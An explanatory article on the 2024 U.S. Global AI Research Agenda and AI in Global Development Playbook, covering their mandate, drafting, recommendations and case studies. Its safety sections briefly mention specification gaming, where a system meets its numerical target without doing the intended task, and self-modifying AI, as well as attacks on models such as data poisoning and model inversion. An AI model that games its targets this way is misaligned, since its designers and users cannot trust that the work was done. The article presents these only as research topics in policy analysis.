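# The Global AI Research Agenda and the AI in Global Development Playbook (U.S. State Department and USAID, 2024)

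## The mandate and the drafting, October 2023 to September 2024

The U.S. State Department and the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) published the Global AI Research Agenda and the AI in Global Development Playbook in September 2024. The Research Agenda recommends topics and practices for AI research outside the United States. The Playbook advises governments, companies and donors on building and using AI in low- and middle-income countries. President Biden had ordered both documents in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and his administration dismantled USAID the same year.

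### The agency, the order and the framework

USAID was the main U.S. foreign aid agency until 2025. It mostly paid other organisations, such as charities, contractors and universities, to run programmes in health, farming, education and disaster relief. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, credited USAID's disaster and humanitarian assistance with getting lifesaving help to people in acute need. The agency had limited experience with AI. Its Office of Inspector General (USAID OIG) counted 14 AI systems in the agency's May 2023 inventory, five of them in global health.

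An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It binds the officials it names, but it can reach private companies only where an existing law gives the president that power. It cannot bind foreign governments, only Congress can appropriate money to carry it out, and a later president can cancel it. Section 13 of Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), made its implementation subject to available funds and gave nobody a right to enforce it in court. Biden could therefore require the State Department and USAID to write the two documents, but could not require foreign governments or private companies to follow them.

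The order also tied the Playbook to an existing text, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published this voluntary guidance in January 2023 for organisations that build or use AI. It divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: set the policies, assign responsibilities and decide who answers for the system.
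- Map: describe what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm.
- Measure: test for those harms and track them, with numbers where possible.
- Manage: decide which risks matter most, act on them and keep watching after release.

Suppose a ministry of agriculture wants a model that estimates crop yields from satellite images. Mapping might reveal that the developer trained it on large farms on another continent. To measure the problem, the ministry would compare the model's estimates with actual harvests on local smallholdings. It could manage the problem by retraining the model or by continuing the old field surveys alongside it. Governing means deciding beforehand who in the ministry can stop the model's use. These steps require local test data and staff who know how to use them, and many poorer countries are short of both. The order required the Playbook to adapt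 the framework to such places.

### Section 11(c), clause by clause

Section 11 of the order dealt with American leadership abroad. It put the State Department in the lead on AI diplomacy and assigned technical standards to the Commerce Department and cross-border risks to critical infrastructure to the Department of Homeland Security. Subsection (c), whose stated purpose was to promote "safe, responsible, and rights-affirming" AI abroad, called for the two documents within 365 days, by 29 October 2024.

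Clause (i) required the Secretary of State and USAID's Administrator to publish the Playbook in coordination with the Secretary of Commerce, who acted through the director of NIST. They had to adapt the framework's principles, guidelines and best practices to the "social, technical, economic, governance, human rights, and security conditions" outside the United States, and draw on lessons from development programmes' past use of AI.

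Clause (ii) concerned the Research Agenda. The same two officials led, this time in collaboration with the Secretary of Energy, whose department runs the national laboratories, and the Director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large funder of basic research. The order told them to "develop" an agenda to guide the aims and conduct of AI research abroad, but used "publish" only for the Playbook. Paragraph (A) required principles, guidelines, priorities and best practices for developing and adopting AI safely, responsibly, beneficially and sustainably around the world. Paragraph (B) required the drafters to address AI's effects on labour markets in different countries, the only subject the order singled out for the Research Agenda, and to recommend ways of reducing the risks.

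Apart from the word "development" in the Playbook's title, nothing in subsection (c) mentions poor countries. It refers to conditions beyond U.S. borders, which include those in France as well as those in Malawi. The drafters themselves narrowed the Playbook to poorer countries. Subsection (c) also required nothing beyond the two texts. In the neighbouring subsections on standards and on critical infrastructure, Biden required a plan and then, within 180 days, a report to him on the actions taken. He asked for no such report on the Playbook or the Research Agenda, so the agencies could meet the mandate in full without showing that anyone had used either one.

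### Earlier work the drafters drew on

The drafters could draw on earlier work at USAID. The agency's *Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2022) argued that AI was about to spread in poorer countries, because new techniques could work where data were scarce, and that it would probably play a part in all 17 Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members set for 2030. It also warned that governments and others could use AI for surveillance, censorship and the targeting of individuals. Digital Watch, in *USAID unveils Artificial Intelligence Action Plan for its development work*, summarised the plan as three commitments: to use AI responsibly in USAID's own programmes, to strengthen the digital ecosystems of partner countries, and to work with others on a global agenda for responsible AI. The second is the most concrete. ICTworks, a website for people who use technology in development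 work, reported that the plan called for investment in data infrastructure and governance, in each country's own ability to hold AI systems to account, and in a skilled workforce. The Playbook covers many of the same topics.

A second source came from the United Nations during the drafting. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a U.S.-led resolution on using "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, the Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI alone. The resolution did not bind member states, but it let the drafters present their approach of pursuing AI's benefits and reducing its risks together as one that every government had already accepted.

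The third, the U.S. Department of State's *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, came closest to what clause (i) required. NIST uses "profile" to mean a document that adapts the general framework to one setting or concern. The State Department wrote this one with NIST and USAID as a practical guide for governments, companies and civil society groups that want their use of AI to respect international human rights. It adapted the framework to human rights, one of the six kinds of conditions the order listed, and the Playbook had to do the same for all six.

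### The two requests for information

Each document began with a request for information, a public notice in which a U.S. agency asks for comments before it writes. USAID's *AI in Global Development Playbook* (2024), the first of these notices, appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, on 26 January 2024. Comments of up to ten pages were due by 1 March. USAID and the State Department limited the Playbook to "Global Majority" countries, which they roughly equated with low- and middle-income countries, and said they especially wanted to hear from people who lived or worked there.

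The notice contained 18 questions under three headings. Five dealt with opportunities, risks and barriers: which uses of AI were most promising for the Sustainable Development Goals and humanitarian aid, which were most harmful, and how the effects differed for marginalised groups. Another five dealt with the enabling environment, the notice's term for data, money, skills, infrastructure and compute (the processing power needed to train and run AI models). The remaining eight covered policy and public participation, including which AI policies helped or hurt, how AI might change jobs and competition, and whether anyone could hold an organisation accountable when its system did harm. In the last question, the agencies asked for names of other organisations to consult. A USAID official told FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, that the agency was thinking about "equitable access" to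 tools that might widen existing gaps.

The second notice, USAID's *Global AI Research Agenda* (2024), followed on 14 March, with comments due by 10 April. Commenters had 27 days, less time than for the first notice, but they had more to respond to because the drafting committee had already settled on three goals and a provisional outline. The goals were to use international research partnerships to make AI safer, to identify what researchers should study about AI's effects on people in different languages, cultures and economies, and to address labour markets. On labour markets, the committee noted that leading AI companies sit mostly in rich countries, while the people who label their data and rate their models' answers live in many others. It added that cheap access to finished models could change the amount, pay and nature of work in unpredictable ways.

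The outline had four parts: principles for international research, best practices, research priorities, and labour markets. Under priorities the committee listed

- sociotechnical research, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it;
- fundamental AI research through international collaboration and shared infrastructure;
- applications to problems such as climate, food security and health;
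- misuse, including surveillance, threats to reliable information and gender-based violence;
- safe, secure, inclusive and trustworthy AI.

The committee asked whether the outline lacked anything, which ethical criteria conferences, journals and funders already applied, which international partnerships had worked and which had been difficult, and how researchers could get access to compute and data. It also asked what "downstream" users of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, needed from the developers of those models.

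The fullest account of what followed is of the Playbook's drafting. More than 60 organisations and individuals answered the January notice, according to *AI 在全球发展中的 PLAYBOOK* (2024), a Chinese translation of the published text. The drafters combined the answers with a review of existing reports and case studies, then held 13 virtual consultations with governments, civil society groups, development organisations, philanthropies and companies from countries at different stages of development. The sectors that came up most were health, education, agriculture, energy, climate, transport and public services. Finance and manufacturing came up less often. The English executive summary, reprinted in ICTworks' *Introducing the United States AI in Global Development Playbook* (2024), reports consultation with "hundreds" of officials, organisations, firms and individuals. That figure is plausible if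 each session had a few dozen participants, but the summary does not break it down. The drafters also collected views, under the same three headings as the notice, at *AI in global development* (2024), a workshop for attendees of AI for Good, a United Nations programme on AI.

### Three submissions and what became of them

Three of the responses show how differently outsiders understood the task. All three came from organisations headquartered in the United States, so they do not show what respondents in poorer countries wanted.

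The most detailed response is Meinhardt, Friedman, Badi Uz Zaman and colleagues (2024), *Response to USAID's Request for Information on AI in Global Development Playbook*. Its eleven signatories wrote on behalf of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) and The Asia Foundation, a development organisation active in more than 20 Asia-Pacific countries. They mainly asked USAID to build on local perspectives and tailor its advice to each country, because incomes, infrastructure and government capacity vary so much. For example, laws in Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Vietnam keep citizens' data inside the country, which leaves developers dependent on domestic computing, but as of 2023 Bangladesh had only seven data centres and Sri Lanka three. Stanford HAI (2024) and The Asia Foundation also wanted USAID to promote fair pay for data enrichment work, the human labelling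 and checking that AI systems depend on, and argued for regional research institutes where poorer countries could share data, compute and talent.

The published Playbook adopts the main request by giving priority to locally led solutions, down to single communities, and rejecting any one-size-fits-all approach. It also recommends decent work for data enrichment workers. Two of its case studies cover organisations named in the Stanford letter, the Indian data-labelling enterprise Karya and the African Content Moderators Union. This may be a coincidence, as the press had covered both. The Playbook does not include the proposed research institutes, although it encourages joint research and shared infrastructure.

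BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Salesforce, put cross-border data transfers first in its response, *United States Agency for International Development Request for Information* (2024). BSA argued that developers train AI systems on data from many countries, so restrictions on moving data slow AI down and leave some populations and languages out of the training data. It cited a World Bank estimate that lifting restrictive data policies would raise countries' productivity by about 4.5 percent on average. BSA's members sell cloud storage and data processing across borders, so they had a direct interest in easing these restrictions. The Stanford letter discussed the same kind of laws, but it noted that governments had passed many of them to protect national security and digital sovereignty, and it did not call for their removal.

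BSA also asked USAID to support worldwide adoption of the NIST framework, saying it gives organisations a common language for risk. It wanted impact assessments, which are structured reviews of the harm a system might do, for high-risk uses only. Under its proposal, the developer would disclose a system's capabilities, known limits and intended use, and the organisation deploying the system would monitor it for problems in use.

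The Playbook largely matches what BSA wanted on data transfers. It advises donors to invest in data governance that lets data flow freely across borders, though it adds that the people who produce the data should benefit. It also builds on the NIST framework, but the order had already required that. It departs from BSA's position on assessments by advising companies to carry out human rights due diligence before they release AI tools, without limiting this to high-risk systems.

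ACT | The App Association, which represents small software developers, sent the least substantial of the three submissions. *Comments of ACT* (2024) asked USAID to encourage investment and innovation and to align the Playbook with the association's AI policy principles, which it attached. The letter discusses American consumers at length but barely mentions poorer countries, and it described the NIST framework as "planned" more than a year after NIST had issued it. The Playbook neither adopts nor mentions ACT's principles, but it shares the association's preference for voluntary measures in one area. For newer problems such as synthetic content, which officials and experts are still learning about, it recommends voluntary guidance and describes early regulation as inappropriate.

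The agencies finished more than a month before their deadline. Digital Policy Alert's *Global AI Research Agenda* entry dates the Research Agenda to 20 September 2024, and AIhub's *US Global AI Research Agenda report released* (2024), posted on 25 September, reported both documents as that week's news.

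## What the Global AI Research Agenda recommends

The Research Agenda is 42 pages long, with about ten pages on labour markets. It contains three principles for AI research outside the United States, five research priorities, and practices for funders, for conferences and journals, and for research teams.

The principles in the Global AI Research Agenda are inclusion and equity, responsible research conduct, and partnership and collaboration. The Agenda acknowledges that no consensus exists on principles for AI research, so these are the agencies' own proposal. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Global AI Research Agenda*, the Agenda refers to three existing texts: Biden's order, the UN resolution of March 2024, and the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Those texts mainly concern how people should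 build, use and govern AI. Research raises further questions, such as who chooses the topic, who keeps the data and who gets credit as an author.

If a university in California and one in Kenya build a dataset of crop diseases together, but the Californians pick the crops, store the images and train the model, the partnership does little for equity. The agencies had this kind of problem in mind when they asked for comments in March 2024. USAID wanted to know whether good practice should differ between partnerships with developed and emerging economies, and between academic, commercial and government partners.

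### The five priorities

The drafters changed their provisional outline before publication. The final priorities are

- sociotechnical research;
- inclusive research infrastructure;
- AI for global challenges;
- fundamental research, including safety;
- labour markets.

The Global AI Research Agenda drops the outline's separate heading for misuse, though it covers synthetic content, one form of misuse, under safety. It also gives infrastructure its own heading, whereas the outline grouped it with fundamental research.

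The Research Agenda supplements the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2023), which sets out what federal agencies should study and fund. It covers four of the plan's nine strategies: fundamental research, collaboration between people and AI, shared data and testing environments, and international cooperation. The plan describes the research problems in more technical detail and is written mostly for American researchers.

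Sociotechnical research matters abroad because the same model can affect people differently in different places. The March notice gave mental health, job loss and discrimination as examples of effects to study. The White House plan adds questions about people who work alongside AI, including when a person and a machine should hand control to each other, how using the system affects a worker's skills, and how much it can display before the user stops taking it in. The plan also warns that a "human in the loop", a person who checks the system's output, does not always catch its errors, even though the arrangement looks safer. A ministry that plans to have one official review thousands of automated benefit decisions would need to know how well a person can catch errors at that volume.

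On infrastructure, the plan observes that many AI researchers leave universities for companies because companies have the data and the compute. It asks for

- language tools for neglected languages, including those with no written form;
- datasets that record who labelled them and whom they leave out;
- ways to study confidential data without exposing it.

The Global AI Research Agenda mentions federated learning, a technique in which several institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. Each institution trains the model on its own records and sends only the changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. This could suit countries whose laws require citizens' data to stay in the country, though each institution still needs computers, and the changes can leak information about the records.

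Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, discussed AI for global challenges in its response to the March notice. It argued that developers mostly pursue uses that will sell in rich countries, which draws skilled people and compute away from work with greater social benefit. It asked the agencies to identify promising projects for the Sustainable Development Goals and resource them properly. The White House plan also warns against "technology solutionism", the habit of applying technology to problems it does not suit. For example, a better flood forecast saves lives only if someone can warn the villages in time.

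Fundamental research covers the methods behind AI systems. In this area, the Global AI Research Agenda recommends that researchers develop algorithms that use less energy and computing power, and that they give environmental impact as much weight as performance. Such algorithms would also help universities that cannot afford large clusters of chips.

### What "safety" covers

The drafters covered four safety topics: synthetic content, cybersecurity, benchmarks and standards, and system design.

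Synthetic content is AI-generated text, images, audio or video. Researchers look for ways to detect it, label it or trace where it came from. Detection tools need testing in each language and medium, because a tool that works on English news articles may fail on voice messages in Hausa.

Cybersecurity includes protecting the AI systems themselves from attacks, and the White House plan gives several examples. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the data from which a model learns. An attacker can also change an image or a recording too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the model misread it. In model inversion, the attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct private data from its training. The plan notes that a defender has to stop every attack, since an attacker needs only one to succeed.

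A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks for comparing systems. A standard sets out how to build or test a system, or how well it must perform. Benchmarks in English reveal little about how a model behaves in Amharic, so this work has an international side. The plan also identifies the harder problem of deciding how much testing is enough before release, when a system can respond differently to the same input and nobody can fully explain its answers. Finally, system design means preventing harm at every stage, starting with the first choice of data, instead of adding filters to a finished product.

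These four topics do not include loss of human control or catastrophic risk, although the U.S. government had already put both on a research list. In May 2023, the White House plan listed "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) among its long-term risks, and mentioned self-modifying AI as one route to it. The plan also named specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical target without doing the task its designers wanted, and large-scale harm from AI's spread into every part of daily life. It said these risks were hard to quantify and needed more research.

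All of this appears in the plan's fourth strategy, on safety and security, which is not one of the four that the Research Agenda covers. The Research Agenda may omit the subject because Biden's order gave the Commerce Department much of the work on testing the most powerful models. A researcher could still study specification gaming under system design or benchmarks. But a funder abroad who used the Research Agenda's priorities as a checklist would find no heading for loss of control, although the risk would cross borders as easily as synthetic content does.

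### Labour markets

The labour section covers automation and augmentation, inequality between countries, algorithmic management and possible mitigations. Automation means that AI does a task in a person's place, while augmentation means that a person uses AI to do the task faster or better. The same tool can do both. For example, a translation system might replace translators of routine manuals and help those who handle contracts work faster.

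Economists often begin by measuring how exposed each occupation is to AI. They divide the occupation into tasks and calculate the share that AI could do or speed up. If AI could do or speed up eight of a clerk's 20 tasks, the job is 40 percent exposed. Combining these scores with the number of people in each job gives a national estimate. Partnership on AI asked for these estimates for each low- and middle-income country, but called the method "directional and partial". It requires detailed occupational data, which many of these countries lack, so researchers would have to develop substitutes. An exposure score also doesn't show whether AI will replace the clerk or help her.

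Even augmentation can reduce employment. If AI lets each call-centre agent handle twice as many calls and the number of calls stays the same, the company needs half as many agents. If the lower cost attracts enough new business, it may need more agents than before. Partnership on AI drew on Klinova and Korinek's *AI and Shared Prosperity* (2021), which traces indirect effects that a study of one company would mostly miss. Lower prices can raise demand, suppliers and customers gain or lose work, competitors lose business, and workers and capital move elsewhere.

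Some of these effects cross borders. An American company that automates customer support may end its contract with a call centre in Manila without laying off anyone at home. Partnership on AI pointed out that customer support, entry-level programming and data analysis were among the first uses of the new AI systems, and that many middle-income countries had built their growth strategies on the same services. These countries would lose more than present jobs, because they expected such work to lead to better-paid industries. Partnership on AI also wanted research on whether rapidly rising inequality could threaten democratic and international stability. That question is much more speculative, since the answer depends on how large the economic shock turns out to be.

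Algorithmic management means using software to assign, schedule, monitor or rate people's work. A delivery rider might get orders, pay rates and penalties from an app without speaking to a manager. Counting jobs would not capture this, because the rider is still employed. Partnership on AI therefore asked for studies of job quality as well as employment and wages. It warned that AI was already harming workers' physical and mental health by making work more intense, and added that research on giving workers a say in how employers design and use AI had mostly covered rich countries.

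The usual legal protections also reach fewer people in poorer countries. Partnership on AI cited a 2018 estimate by the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, that 60 percent of the world's workers are in informal employment, where labour law often does not apply in practice. It reported early evidence that buyers who trust AI predictions offer informal sellers lower prices and make them take on more of the risk. A retraining scheme run through employers would not help informal workers.

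The order required the Agenda to recommend ways of reducing such risks. The Agenda does include mitigations, but it presents many of them as suggestions from unnamed organisations rather than as its own recommendations. There were reasons for caution, since evidence from poorer countries was thin and American agencies have no authority over labour law there. Still, a labour ministry looking for the U.S. government's advice would often find only ideas that others had proposed. The Agenda fully met the order's requirement to address labour markets but only partly met its requirement to make recommendations.

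### Data enrichment work as an example

The Research Agenda's treatment of data enrichment work moves from a gap in knowledge to questions and then to remedies. These workers draw boxes around pedestrians in street photographs, transcribe speech, rate a chatbot's answers or remove violent material. Nobody has a reliable count of them. Partnership on AI put the number at nearly 163 million, but its source, Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany's *How many online workers are there in the world?* (2021), counted freelancer profiles registered on online labour platforms. Those profiles include designers and programmers, and most had never obtained work through the platform. *Artificial intelligence is not as artificial as you might think* (2025), published by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, gives a World Bank range of 150 to 430 million data workers, but the Bank was estimating online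 gig workers of every kind. EDRi explains that an exact figure is hard to reach because many data workers are freelancers without formal contracts.

The terms of employment are just as unclear. One worker may be employed by an outsourcing company, another may be paid per image through a website, and a third may work for a subcontractor without knowing which AI developer will use the result. These differences can determine whether a minimum wage applies and whom a worker can hold responsible for unpaid wages. The Research Agenda asks researchers to trace this value chain from the AI developer down to the worker. Partnership on AI had proposed four steps for this: listing the types of employment, measuring how common each one is, identifying the companies at every stage, and finding out how these arrangements affect workers.

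The Global AI Research Agenda also recommends experiments on whether working conditions change the quality of the data. A researcher could give two groups of workers the same medical images, pay one group a steady hourly wage and the other a few cents per image, and compare both groups' labels with those of specialists. The researcher could then train a model on each set of labels to see whether any difference in quality affected the models' performance. If it did, developers would have a commercial reason to improve working conditions, and safety researchers would have a reason to study them.

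So far the evidence that treating data workers better improves data quality is weak. Partnership on AI cited its own case study of the AI company DeepMind, which adopted guidelines for the treatment of data workers and a standard ethics review for its teams' projects. The study found anecdotal signs of better data, but no one had measured the improvement. DeepMind was also a founding member of the partnership, so the case needs independent confirmation.

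Partnership on AI's proposed remedies start with developers, who could adopt guidelines for hiring data workers, publish reports on their suppliers and give workers' representatives a part in revising the rules. These remedies are all voluntary, and they depend on developers knowing who works for their suppliers, which researchers have not yet established. In *Prioritizing Workers in the US Global AI Research Agenda*, the organisation says that the Research Agenda and the Playbook include many of its main recommendations, among them research on the data supply chain and on job quality. It does not say which document contains which recommendations.

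SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, tried to trace part of the chain and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 companies that supply human data work. SOMO used only public information and says its list is probably incomplete. The list also does not include pay or contract terms, for which researchers would need company records or surveys of workers. Seventeen months after the Research Agenda asked researchers to investigate the problem, GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report from the German government's development agency, still found fragmented and opaque supply chains across South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Workers there had informal arrangements, little social protection and far less power than their employers and the technology companies.

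### Practices without a budget

The drafters said the Research Agenda brought no new U.S. funding, so they could only try to influence people who already had money or authority. The recommended practices address three such groups: funders, who decide which projects go ahead and on what conditions; conferences and journals, which decide what a paper must disclose before they accept it; and research teams, who choose their partners, methods and participants.

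The drafters had existing models for all three. For funders, the White House plan had suggested boards that would review AI projects for harm to society, much as medical ethics boards protect patients, and steer researchers away from risky work with no clear benefit. Partnership on AI sent the drafters guidance on publishing AI research safely. It also sent proposals for making conferences more responsible, written with the Canadian research organisation CIFAR and Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute. Its main advice to research teams was to involve workers and affected communities, and it wanted their experience to count as evidence alongside academic work.

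Some of these practices cost very little. A journal can change its submission form to require authors to describe who labelled their data. A university or foundation can adopt a research question from the Research Agenda without waiting for Congress, and the National Science Foundation could favour such questions within its existing budget. But surveying data workers in a dozen countries requires field staff, interpreters and several years of salaries, and shared computing centres cost far more. The priorities meant to include poorer countries were therefore among the hardest to pursue without new money, and researchers in those countries had the least money of their own.

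## What the AI in Global Development Playbook recommends

USAID's Playbook runs to 46 pages and has a chapter on each of eight areas. Every chapter opens with opportunities and challenges, presents at least one case study, and gives separate recommendations to governments, to companies, and to donors and philanthropies. Beside them is a note on U.S. support, mostly a list of existing programmes. The main recommendations are:

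| Area | Governments | Companies | Donors and philanthropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and workers | Teach responsible AI at every level of education; support workers whose jobs it disrupts | Develop training together with local communities | Pay universities in poorer countries to design AI courses |
| Digital infrastructure | Lower the risk of investing in power and broadband, for example with tax breaks and guarantees | Publish how much energy AI systems use | Pay for broadband in underserved areas |
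| Compute and storage | Set up partnerships with companies and civil society to widen access | Offer tiered prices and products that suit local needs | Fund cloud access and share the risk of building computing centres |
| Local datasets | Fund local data collection, with informed consent | Test for cultural, regional and language bias before and after release | Fund datasets and benchmarks, including their upkeep |
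| Evidence of what works | Bring in independent evaluators; move money away from projects that fail | Invest in tools with proven benefits | Pay for evaluation alongside long-term project funding |
| Governance | Set up oversight of misuse across all departments | Check human rights risks before release; vet customers | Support local news media and fact-checkers, especially around elections |
| Openness and transparency | Require audits and suitable disclosure of data and algorithms | Document systems and explain their outputs in terms users understand | Fund practical transparency tools |
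| Climate | Promote investment in clean power, storage and grids | Develop AI that needs less energy | Choose AI projects that help the climate |

The Playbook gives no cost or deadline for any of these recommendations and does not rank them. A ministry that can afford only one new programme would have to decide for itself whether to train teachers or subsidise cloud computing.

### Skills, power and computing

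The skills chapter defines AI education broadly. Alongside programming and cybersecurity, *AI 在全球发展中的 PLAYBOOK*, the Chinese translation, lists gender studies, history, psychology and linguistics, since people with that training can help engineers foresee how a system will affect its users. Kisii University in Kenya, for example, redesigned its undergraduate AI teaching to include ethics and had industry practitioners teach part of it. A Mozilla Foundation grant programme supported the change.

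The Playbook's chapters on infrastructure, compute and climate have conflicting goals. The Playbook aims for more people in poorer countries to train and run models, which takes electricity that many grids cannot reliably supply, but it also aims for lower emissions. Besides clean power, its main recommendation for resolving this conflict is to use smaller models. It notes that a general-purpose generative model can need orders of magnitude more computation than a specialised model that does the same task equally well. For example, a clinic that wants software to read chest X-rays doesn't need a general-purpose model.

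The Playbook also mentions three ways to shrink a model. Pruning removes the parts that contribute least to the model's results. Quantisation stores the model's numbers with less precision to save memory. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. All three can make the model less accurate, so a user has to test the smaller model on the actual task.

The executive summary on ICTworks proposes cloud services and wider access to application programming interfaces (APIs) for developers without powerful computers. An API lets a program send requests to a model on someone else's servers. This is the cheapest way for a start-up to begin, but it then depends on another company's prices and terms.

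### Data, evidence and misuse

The Playbook's longest set of case studies is about data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, ran a competition in 2018 in which Māori speakers recorded more than 300 hours of annotated audio. It used the recordings to build speech recognition software and wrote its own rules for protecting the data. The Playbook recommends that Indigenous and marginalised groups control the collection, ownership and use of their data in this way. It also supports free data flows across borders, which can conflict with this recommendation because a foreign company could train a commercial product on a speech archive once it has left the community. The Playbook does not explain who should decide when a community refuses to share any of its data.

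The AI in Global Development Playbook recommends that evaluators of a diagnostic tool measure what happens to patients and compare the tool with the alternatives. A tool may make few errors in the laboratory and still help nobody if nurses ignore it or patients cannot get treatment. For schools, the Playbook suggests measuring dropout and graduation rates.

The governance chapter deals mostly with misuse. It warns that deepfakes (realistic but false images, recordings or videos) may do more harm in local elections and in countries where a platform has few users, because companies moderate less there and independent fact-checkers work more slowly. The Playbook suggests that many governments can rely on existing regulators, such as those for health or finance, to oversee AI in their own sectors. It would allow AI surveillance only under the strictest safeguards, and it says companies should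 vet their customers to avoid selling such technology to governments or groups that would abuse it. Vetting could cost a company sales, and the Playbook proposes no penalty for companies that don't do it.

The Playbook's chapter on openness distinguishes explaining a model from being open about it. Even if nobody can trace why a large neural network gave a particular answer, its developer can still disclose the training data, test results and unsuitable uses. The Playbook also describes benefits of open models, which outsiders can inspect and adapt at lower cost. The main argument it gives against releasing the most capable models is that they are almost impossible to take back once published.

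### The school warning system in Guanajuato

The state of Guanajuato in central Mexico built an early-warning system for its public junior high schools with technical help from the World Bank. *SATPE* (Ricaurte and Nájera, 2024), a study for the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, describes how it works. The education ministry combines school records, a learning survey, the state's catalogue of schools and information on teachers. A model called XGBoost then uses 16 variables to estimate each student's risk of dropping out. It builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The system marks each student red for the highest risk, yellow for some risk or green for none. Schools receive a list of the students at highest risk and a framework for deciding how to help them.

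The model's errors affect who gets this help. A school loses some time when the model flags a student who would have stayed, but a student the model misses may leave school without anyone having tried to prevent it.

In September 2022, while the ministry was still training the model, three consultancies (Itad, Athena Infonomics and PIT Policy Lab) and Women in Digital Transformation began reviewing it with a USAID grant. The project ran until April 2023, according to Itad's *USAID's Equitable AI Challenge* (2022). The reviewers worked on anonymised training data with AI Fairness 360, IBM's free toolkit for finding and reducing bias. According to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI), what they set out to test included the input data and the preliminary results.

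One standard test for this kind of bias compares miss rates. For girls, the miss rate is

missed at-risk girls ÷ all at-risk girls.

The evaluator calculates the same ratio for boys. If the model misses 14 percent of at-risk girls and 10 percent of at-risk boys, it works less well for girls, even if its overall accuracy is high. This gap can arise when the data capture boys' reasons for leaving school better than girls'. Mexico's national statistics on why young people leave school include housework and pregnancy, which a record of grades would not show directly.

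The reviewers reported their finding as a share. Itad's *Promoting more equitable and ethical AI use* (2024) says the bias "would have led to four in 100 at-risk girls being unidentified". Athena Infonomics' *Equitable AI in Education* and USAID's web page on its AI projects both give "up to 4%". The Chinese translation of the Playbook instead describes the system as failing to identify more than 4,000 girls.

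The two figures are very hard to reconcile. If 4,000 girls were 4 percent of those at risk of dropping out, 100,000 would have been at risk, almost two in three of the 154,677 girls Ricaurte and Nájera count in all of the state's junior high schools. Only half of the public junior high schools used the system in its first year, which makes the number even less plausible. The state's junior high dropout rate was 3.1 percent in 2022–23. At that rate, about 4,800 girls would drop out in a year, and 4 percent of them is roughly 190. A broader definition of risk would give a higher number, but probably hundreds rather than thousands. Someone may have applied the 4 percent to a much larger group than girls at risk.

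The evaluators' figure is therefore safer, though it is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model missed four in 100 at-risk girls in total, or that the bias added four misses to those the model would have made anyway. The second reading is more likely, because a model that missed only four in 100 would be remarkably accurate. The evaluators' summaries do not give the miss rates for girls and boys before and after the correction, which would show which reading is right. Itad also describes girls the system would have missed if nobody had intervened, while the Playbook's wording suggests it had already missed them.

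Finding the bias before the ministry extended the system to all 1,342 schools was useful. The reviewers also wrote an ethics guide and a checklist for AI deployment that others can use, ran workshops for ministry staff, and presented the lessons to officials from four Indian states. But none of this shows whether the corrected system keeps girls in school. Ricaurte and Nájera, writing a month after the Playbook came out, concluded that the system had not helped to reduce dropout. They relied on documents, information requests and three interviews, so they did not measure the system's effect either. In the first year, the ministry had divided the participating schools into a group that used the system to intervene and a control group. Comparing dropout in the two groups would show much more about the system's effect than the 4 percent figure does.

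Ricaurte and Nájera also looked at consent. The ministry reused data collected for other purposes and decided its existing privacy notice was enough. That notice mentions adding to databases and "operating and statistical effects", but not predicting which children will drop out, and many parents had agreed to it only tacitly. The Playbook recommends informed consent for local data collection, and this case shows that an agency can satisfy its own rules without obtaining it.

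### TRACE-TB in India

The Playbook presents TRACE-TB as a model of careful evaluation before expansion. USAID paid for the project, and the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an Indian non-profit, ran it. It includes three tools for different stages of tuberculosis care:

- Software that listens to a recorded cough and estimates whether the person may have the disease.
- An image-recognition program that reads laboratory tests for drug resistance.
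- A model that predicts which patients may stop treatment or do badly, so that health workers can give them more support.

USAID explains that India's tuberculosis programme had moved to recording each patient individually, which produced a large body of data for such models. USAID's web page describes the tools but gives no results, which are in the Playbook. According to the Playbook's Chinese translation, the project had screened more than 100,000 people with the cough tool, identified over 15,000 suspected cases and raised diagnosis by 12 percent. The project had also used the risk model to select more than 26,000 patients for intensive care, and bad outcomes such as interrupted treatment, lasting lung damage and death had fallen by 16 percent.

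The first two numbers show that health workers used the tool widely and that it flagged about 15 percent of the people they screened. A flag is only a reason for further testing. If 1,000 of the 100,000 people had tuberculosis and the tool caught 900 of them, the other 14,100 flags would be false alarms. The tool could still be worthwhile if confirmatory tests are cheap and missed cases spread the disease, but an overloaded laboratory might struggle with that many tests. Judging the tool would require knowing how many cases were confirmed and how many it missed.

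Both percentages are claims about change, but the Playbook does not describe a comparison group for either. Diagnoses could have risen because the project sent more health workers into villages, who would have found more patients even with an ordinary list of questions. They could also have risen because clinics were recovering from the Covid-19 pandemic. It is also unclear whether 12 percent is the rise in the number of diagnosed patients or the share of diagnoses that came through the tool.

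The 16 percent fall in bad outcomes would matter more to patients, and it is even harder to interpret. The model selects who gets extra care, but nurses and community workers provide it. If outcomes improved, the visits may be the cause, and they might have worked as well if nurses had chosen the patients themselves.

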